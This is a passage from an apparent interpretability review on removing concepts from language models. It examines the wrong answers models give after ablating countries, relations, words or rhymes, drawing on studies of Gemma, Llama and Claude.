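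To show that this result is general, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment for many countries and calculate the uncertainty across countries, not prompts, because more paraphrases would only test the same fact again. The results can also depend on the choice of comparison runs. In a separate task, Mazaheri tested 42 components of the model with four ways of pairing the prompts. Each pairing gave between 15 and 23 significant results, but only 14 components were significant in all four.

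### Reserving a direction during training

If removing a concept damages its neighbours because they share directions, one solution is to give the concept its own direction before the model learns another arrangement. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (Fraser, 2026) describes an attempt to do this for the colour red in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder compressed each colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers and normalised them to a vector of length one.

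During training, an extra penalty pulled examples labelled as red towards a fixed direction, (1, 0, 0, 0). This took only about 83 labelled examples, or 0.09 per cent of the training samples, and some labels were deliberately wrong. The other colours could take any arrangement around red.

Suppressing the red direction while the model ran raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to about 0.28. The geometry predicts 0.25 if red turns into a middle grey. The error for orange rose somewhat, and colours at right angles to red were unaffected. Across colours, the error followed the squared cosine between each colour and red almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), as the overlap calculation predicts.

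Permanent removal was less successful at first. Zeroing the weights that read and wrote the red dimension also damaged cyan, and the fit with the prediction fell to an R² of 0.37. Cyan is the opposite of red and apparently lay on the negative side of the same axis. The earlier suppression seems to have removed only positive components, which would explain why it did not damage cyan. An ordinary knockout removes both positive and negative components, so it would probably have damaged cyan as well.

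The researchers fixed this by adding penalties that pushed every colour off the red axis early in training, and only later allowed red onto it. Zeroing the weights then raised the error for red to 0.34, close to the one-third expected from the geometry, and caused no measurable damage to other colours.

This is the cleanest selective removal described here, but the concept has to be chosen before training, and a colour is much simpler than a fact. Fraser has not yet tried the method on transformers, where attention could bring the concept back from other tokens and residual connections could carry it around the reserved direction.

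## What the wrong answers after a knockout show

Suppose a knockout removes the answer "Paris" and leaves most other answers unchanged. The model still completes "The capital of France is" with something, and that wrong answer is another clue to what the model lost. Wrong answers fall into five classes.

| Class | Example | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right type, wrong item | "Rome" | The model lost the country and kept the relation |
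| Right subject, wrong relation | "French" | The model lost the relation and kept the country |
| Generic continuation | "the" | The model kept its grammar and little else |
| Admission of ignorance | "I don't know" | The model registered that it had no answer |
| Nonsense | "few few few" | The knockout broke the model in general |

Each of these readings needs further tests, because different failures can produce the same word. "Rome", for example, might already have been the model's second choice before the knockout.

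### Removing a country or a relation

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and language of ten countries. The model answered every question correctly. They then removed what they took to be its representation of either the country or the relation (capital, currency or language), and listed its five most likely next tokens before and after.

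They removed groups of SAE features rather than a single direction. To find a group, they kept the five most active features at each token in each layer, then linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. They dropped features that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in ordinary text. Each remaining set of linked features was a component, and some components ran through nearly every layer. They removed a component by setting all its features to zero.

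The table shows the most likely tokens for two countries, with probabilities in per cent.

| Question | Clean run | Country removed | Relation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's capital | Beijing 97 | Madrid 39, Warsaw 10, Rome 9.5 | the 12, China 6.7, Beijing 6.4 |
| Nigeria's capital | Abuja 85, Lagos 11 | New 7.7, Islamabad 7.3, Kathmandu 6.0 | Lagos 17, the 12, Nigeria 7.1 |
| China's currency | Yuan 80, Ren 14 | Euro 64, Lira 20, Krone 3.1 | Yuan 59, Ren 14, Yen 1.9 |
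| Nigeria's currency | Naira 93, N 2.9 | Franc 16, Euro 9.1, D 7.4 | Naira 62, Dollar 6.0, Niger 4.3 |
| China's language | Mandarin 59, Chinese 37 | Spanish 49, English 22, French 6.7 | Chinese 24, China 18, Mandarin 11 |
| Nigeria's language | English 72, Ha 11 | English 50, French 31, Spanish 2.1 | Nigeria 40, English 14, Nigerian 9.8 |

Without the country component, the model nearly always gave an answer of the right type. ("New" is presumably the start of "New Delhi".) Removing the relation had less consistent effects. The model answered the capital questions with "the", the country's name or another city in that country, but it still answered the currency questions correctly.

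The model still gave English as Nigeria's language after the Nigeria component was removed, but this may have been a guess. English also got 22 per cent for China's language after the China component was removed, so it seems to be one of the model's default answers to this question.

Two design choices make near misses more likely. The researchers inspected the outputs and picked the components whose removal gave the most "compositional" changes, so they partly selected for the pattern they report. The prompts they used to find the components also begin with three worked examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima." Continuations such as "also" after "The main language in China is" suggest that the runs in the table used these prompts too. If so, the model could get the type of answer from the examples and output "Madrid" even if no internal representation of "capital" survived the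 removal.

A separate test by Deng and colleagues is more convincing. They removed one country's component and amplified another's, using differently worded prompts without examples. The model gave the second country's answer in 96 per cent of cases, or 83 per cent when they used only the most influential feature for each country. Most failures were still the right type of answer but for the wrong country, often the one in the prompt.

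After the researchers removed components from the country task, the model still correctly answered all the other country questions and 93 per cent of translation questions. These tests left out questions that overlapped with what had been removed, but the table shows some of those effects. Removing the China component changed the model's answers from Beijing to Madrid, from the yuan to the euro and from Mandarin to Spanish, so the component stood for the country as a whole.

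Deng and colleagues report the lost answer, the answer that replaces it and the effect on other knowledge for the same kind of intervention, but not for a single fact or a single direction. Their results therefore don't show whether removing one direction could stop a model from naming Beijing as China's capital without affecting its ability to name the yuan as China's currency.

### Missing words and remaining letters

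The same team had the model translate English words. In the clean run, it gave "Amor" a probability of 41 per cent as the Spanish for "love". After the team removed the components for "love", the most likely token was a quotation mark, at 5.9 per cent, followed by "El", "La" and "Malo". The model was still producing Spanish, but apart from "Malo" these tokens are generic openings.

Removing the target language caused the opposite error: the model gave words with the right meaning in the wrong language. Asked for the German word for "red", it ranked "red" first, followed by the Spanish "rojo" and the French "rouge".

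In another task, the model had to give the first letter of a verb. For "break", the clean run gave "B" a probability of 62 per cent and "b" 17 per cent. After the researchers removed the components for "first letter", the top five tokens were K, E, k, A and e, all other letters of "break", with a combined probability of about 68 per cent. Deng and colleagues suggest that the components specifically pick out the first letter, and that removing them leaves a signal to extract some letter from the word.

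The other example supports this less well. After the same removal, the most likely token for "like" was "A", at 13 per cent, although the word has no A. I and E, which are in the word, were also in the top five, but at only 6.8 and 4.6 per cent.

A fluent, generic continuation after a knockout shows that the parts of the model that handle grammar still work, but not whether the fact survived. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude still produces fluent text after losing ten J-lens directions at each token.

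A researcher learns even less about the fact from nonsense. In preliminary tests, Deng and colleagues removed features that fire in many contexts, and the output became incoherent. Some of their attempts to replace one verb task with another produced strings such as "AddTagHelper", a piece of computer code. The model would presumably have failed almost any question in that state.

### A rhyme and a state capital

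*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-known substitution in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, the model ended its second line with "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began writing the second line.

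When the researchers suppressed the group of "rabbit" features there, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that the new line ended in "habit". The suppressed group of features came from a separate network trained to imitate the model's MLPs, and it represented a planned word, not a fact.

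The substitute fits the context because the model had already prepared it as an alternative. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to use that alternative, so the case gives no reason to think the model stores "rhymes with grab it" separately from "rabbit".

The effect may also be rare in other models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the upcoming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of open models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information to choose its rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* likewise found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom plan far ahead.

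A second experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is closer to a France knockout. Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the unmodified model output "Austin". They then suppressed groups of features by negative ablation, which is a stronger intervention than removing them.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals. It also weakened the "Texas" features, while the "say a capital" features stayed about as active as before. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

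This is better evidence than a list of outputs, because the researchers could see which internal features changed along with the answer. They had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. But they chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and they say it gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Four explanations for a near miss

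A model could replace "Paris" with "Rome" after a knockout for at least four reasons. It may store the type of answer separately from the country, so that the knockout removes the country but leaves the type. It may output the answer that ranked second before the knockout. It may default to the capital it would output for any unfamiliar country. Or the knockout may have blocked only the word "Paris", while the model still represents the right city in some other form.

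The idea of separate parts has a history in work on how models recall facts. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2024 that recall is additive. As Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, describe the account, some attention heads contribute information about the subject whatever the question asks, other components contribute information specific to the relation, and the model adds the two. In a simplified form, the score of a possible answer w is

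score(w) = S(w) + R(w)

S is high for words connected with France, and R is high for capitals. "Paris" wins because both are high for it. Removing S leaves every capital with its R, as happened in the three-axis example when Rome overtook Paris.

If R were the same for all capitals, however, removing S would leave them tied. Some other factor would have to determine whether the model answers Rome, Madrid or Tokyo, such as how common each word is or what else the activations contain. The additive account explains why the substitute is a capital, but not which one, so one of the other explanations could also be true.

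Deng and colleagues give an example of what might determine which wrong answer a model gives. When they removed "fish" from a translation question and amplified "here", the model answered with the Spanish and German words for "sea". When they amplified "run" instead, it gave a Spanish word for "river". They suggest that other knowledge about water stayed active and mixed with the new concept. They call this anecdotal, and they replaced one concept with another rather than only removing one, but leftover context could shape a near miss after a simple removal in the same way.

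### Comparing the substitute with the clean run

We can use the clean run to test two of the explanations, the promoted runner-up and the blocked word. Under softmax, the ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on their scores. If a knockout lowers only the score for "Paris", the other words keep the same odds against one another, and the new answer must be the clean run's second choice.

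Deng and colleagues' results for China fail this test. In the clean run, Shanghai had 0.23 per cent and Madrid, which wasn't in the top five, had at most 0.11 per cent. After the removal, Madrid had 39 per cent and Shanghai at most 5 per cent. The odds of Madrid against Shanghai rose at least sixteenfold, so the removal did much more than block "Beijing".

When the relation was removed for Nigeria, the runner-up, Lagos, became the top answer, but its probability rose only from 11 to 17 per cent. If the removal had only lowered Abuja's score, Lagos would have risen to about 70 per cent. A researcher who checked only the ranking would have missed the discrepancy.

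The runner-up explanation is enough for "like", where "A" was already the second most likely letter, behind L. It doesn't explain "break", where K rose to 30 per cent although it wasn't in the clean run's top five.

Testing whether the substitute is just a default answer requires a frequency baseline. How often each capital appears in text is a poor baseline, because a model's defaults can be odd. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Claude that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, then wrote the start of its reply, in which it claimed to have noticed one. When they had implanted nothing, the most likely next word was "elephant".

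It is better to measure the default directly, by giving the model the same prompt with an invented country. The researcher can also remove several countries in turn and compare the wrong answers. If the model falls back on a default, they should be much the same.

Deng and colleagues' results for capitals don't fit this prediction. The top five capitals were all European after removing China and all Asian after removing Nigeria. The currency lists do share the euro, the franc and the krone, and the language lists share English, French and Spanish, so a default is more plausible there. Two countries are too few to settle the question, and the two removed components may also have encoded different information besides the country's identity.

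A swap experiment can avoid testing the model's runner-up by using a replacement that the model was unlikely to choose. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the item Claude was about to name, they used only replacements from outside its ten most likely answers. Swapping the J-lens vectors still brought the replacement into the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

### Asking a question that depends on the answer

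Suppose the model now gives Rome as the capital of France. The researcher can then ask, in a separate prompt with the knockout still in place, which river runs through the capital of France. If "Rome" were already in the context, the model might answer "the Tiber" because of that word alone.

If the answer is the Tiber, the model seems to use whatever replaced Paris in later steps, much as swapping spider for ant changed the number of legs. If it is the Seine, the model may still represent Paris in a form that the knockout didn't remove, which would fit the view that a direction matters for some uses and not others. A third river, such as the Danube, would suggest that the model has no fixed answer for the capital and makes a new guess each time.

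The answer "Seine" is hard to interpret, because the model could go straight from France to its best-known river without identifying the capital. Germany makes a better test because Berlin is on the Spree, while a model that skips the capital would probably answer "Rhine". The question is useful only if the model answers "Spree" in the clean run.

The Tiber could be misleading too, since the knockout may have moved the model towards words connected with Rome in general. Chen and colleagues offer a way to check this, though their experiment replaces a name instead of removing a direction. In one example, they replaced the software SLIB with JDeveloper, an Oracle Corporation product that uses the language Java. They recorded how the replacement changed the activations in some questions, then added that change to the activations halfway through the network for a different question that still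 named SLIB.

For a question about the developer and another about the programming language, they measured how far each moved towards its own answer and away from the other's. Call these changes in log-probability d₁ and d₂. Then

selective part = (d₁ + d₂)/2

shared part = (d₁ − d₂)/2

If the model moves towards "Oracle Corporation" by 2 on both questions, then d₁ is 2 and d₂ is −2. The selective part is 0 and the shared part is 2, so the model has shifted towards one answer whatever the question. If the model moves by 2 towards each question's own answer, the selective part is 2 and the shared part is 0.

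In Llama-3.2-1B, the added change predicted the overall effect of a real replacement fairly well, with 49 per cent less error than a prediction of no change. Most of this apparent success came from an effect that both questions shared. For the selective part of the effect, its predictions were 11.4 per cent worse than predicting no change.

These figures come from a small model, and the researchers scored answers that the small models would almost never give, with a combined median probability below one in ten thousand. In later tests, adding the same change to both questions improved the selective part more than random changes did, so the model's response depends partly on the question.

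For a knockout that changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, the equivalent check is to ask for the capital's river and its main airport. If "Tiber" becomes more likely as an answer to both questions, the knockout is making words about Rome more likely regardless of the question. If "Tiber" becomes more likely only on the river question and "Fiumicino" only on the airport question, the model is probably treating Rome as the capital.

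### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A language model's basic training rewards good guesses, so a model that has lost a fact may guess rather than admit ignorance. The prompts can also encourage guessing. "The capital of France is" is naturally completed with a name, and Deng and colleagues instructed the model in some prompts to answer directly in at most two words.

Developers train chat models to decline some questions they can't answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the mechanism behind these refusals in Gemma 2, using players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They scored each SAE feature by how much more often it fired on one group than the other.

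Across all four entity types, some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones. One unknown-entity feature fired on the invented player Wilson Brown and on a film called "20 Angry Men", but not on LeBron James or "12 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

In a test of 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented a birth date for Wilson Brown.

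They also edited the weights to knock out the unknown-entity direction. This removes a single direction, but it targets the recognition of unfamiliar names rather than a fact. The model refused much less often afterwards. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities turn that default off. When the researchers activated these features for an unknown person called Michael Batkin, the model consistently answered that he played chess. The same mistake can occur without intervention if a name activates the features but the model has no other information about the person.

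Knocking out France could put the model in much the same position. If the removal leaves the known-entity signal intact, the model still processes France as a familiar country and answers, even though it can no longer retrieve the capital. In Gemma 2 2B, the entity-recognition features work best from about layer 9 onwards. Removing France after that point should therefore mostly produce guesses, while removing it earlier might produce more refusals. A researcher can test this prediction with existing methods by reading the known-entity and unknown-entity features during the knockout.

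A refusal doesn't prove that the fact is gone, either. Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to a model that had correctly answered where LeBron James was born, and the model then declined to answer. That direction also weakens the attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity. A knockout that happened to strengthen the same direction could make the model decline to name the capital of France while everything it learned about Paris is still in its weights.
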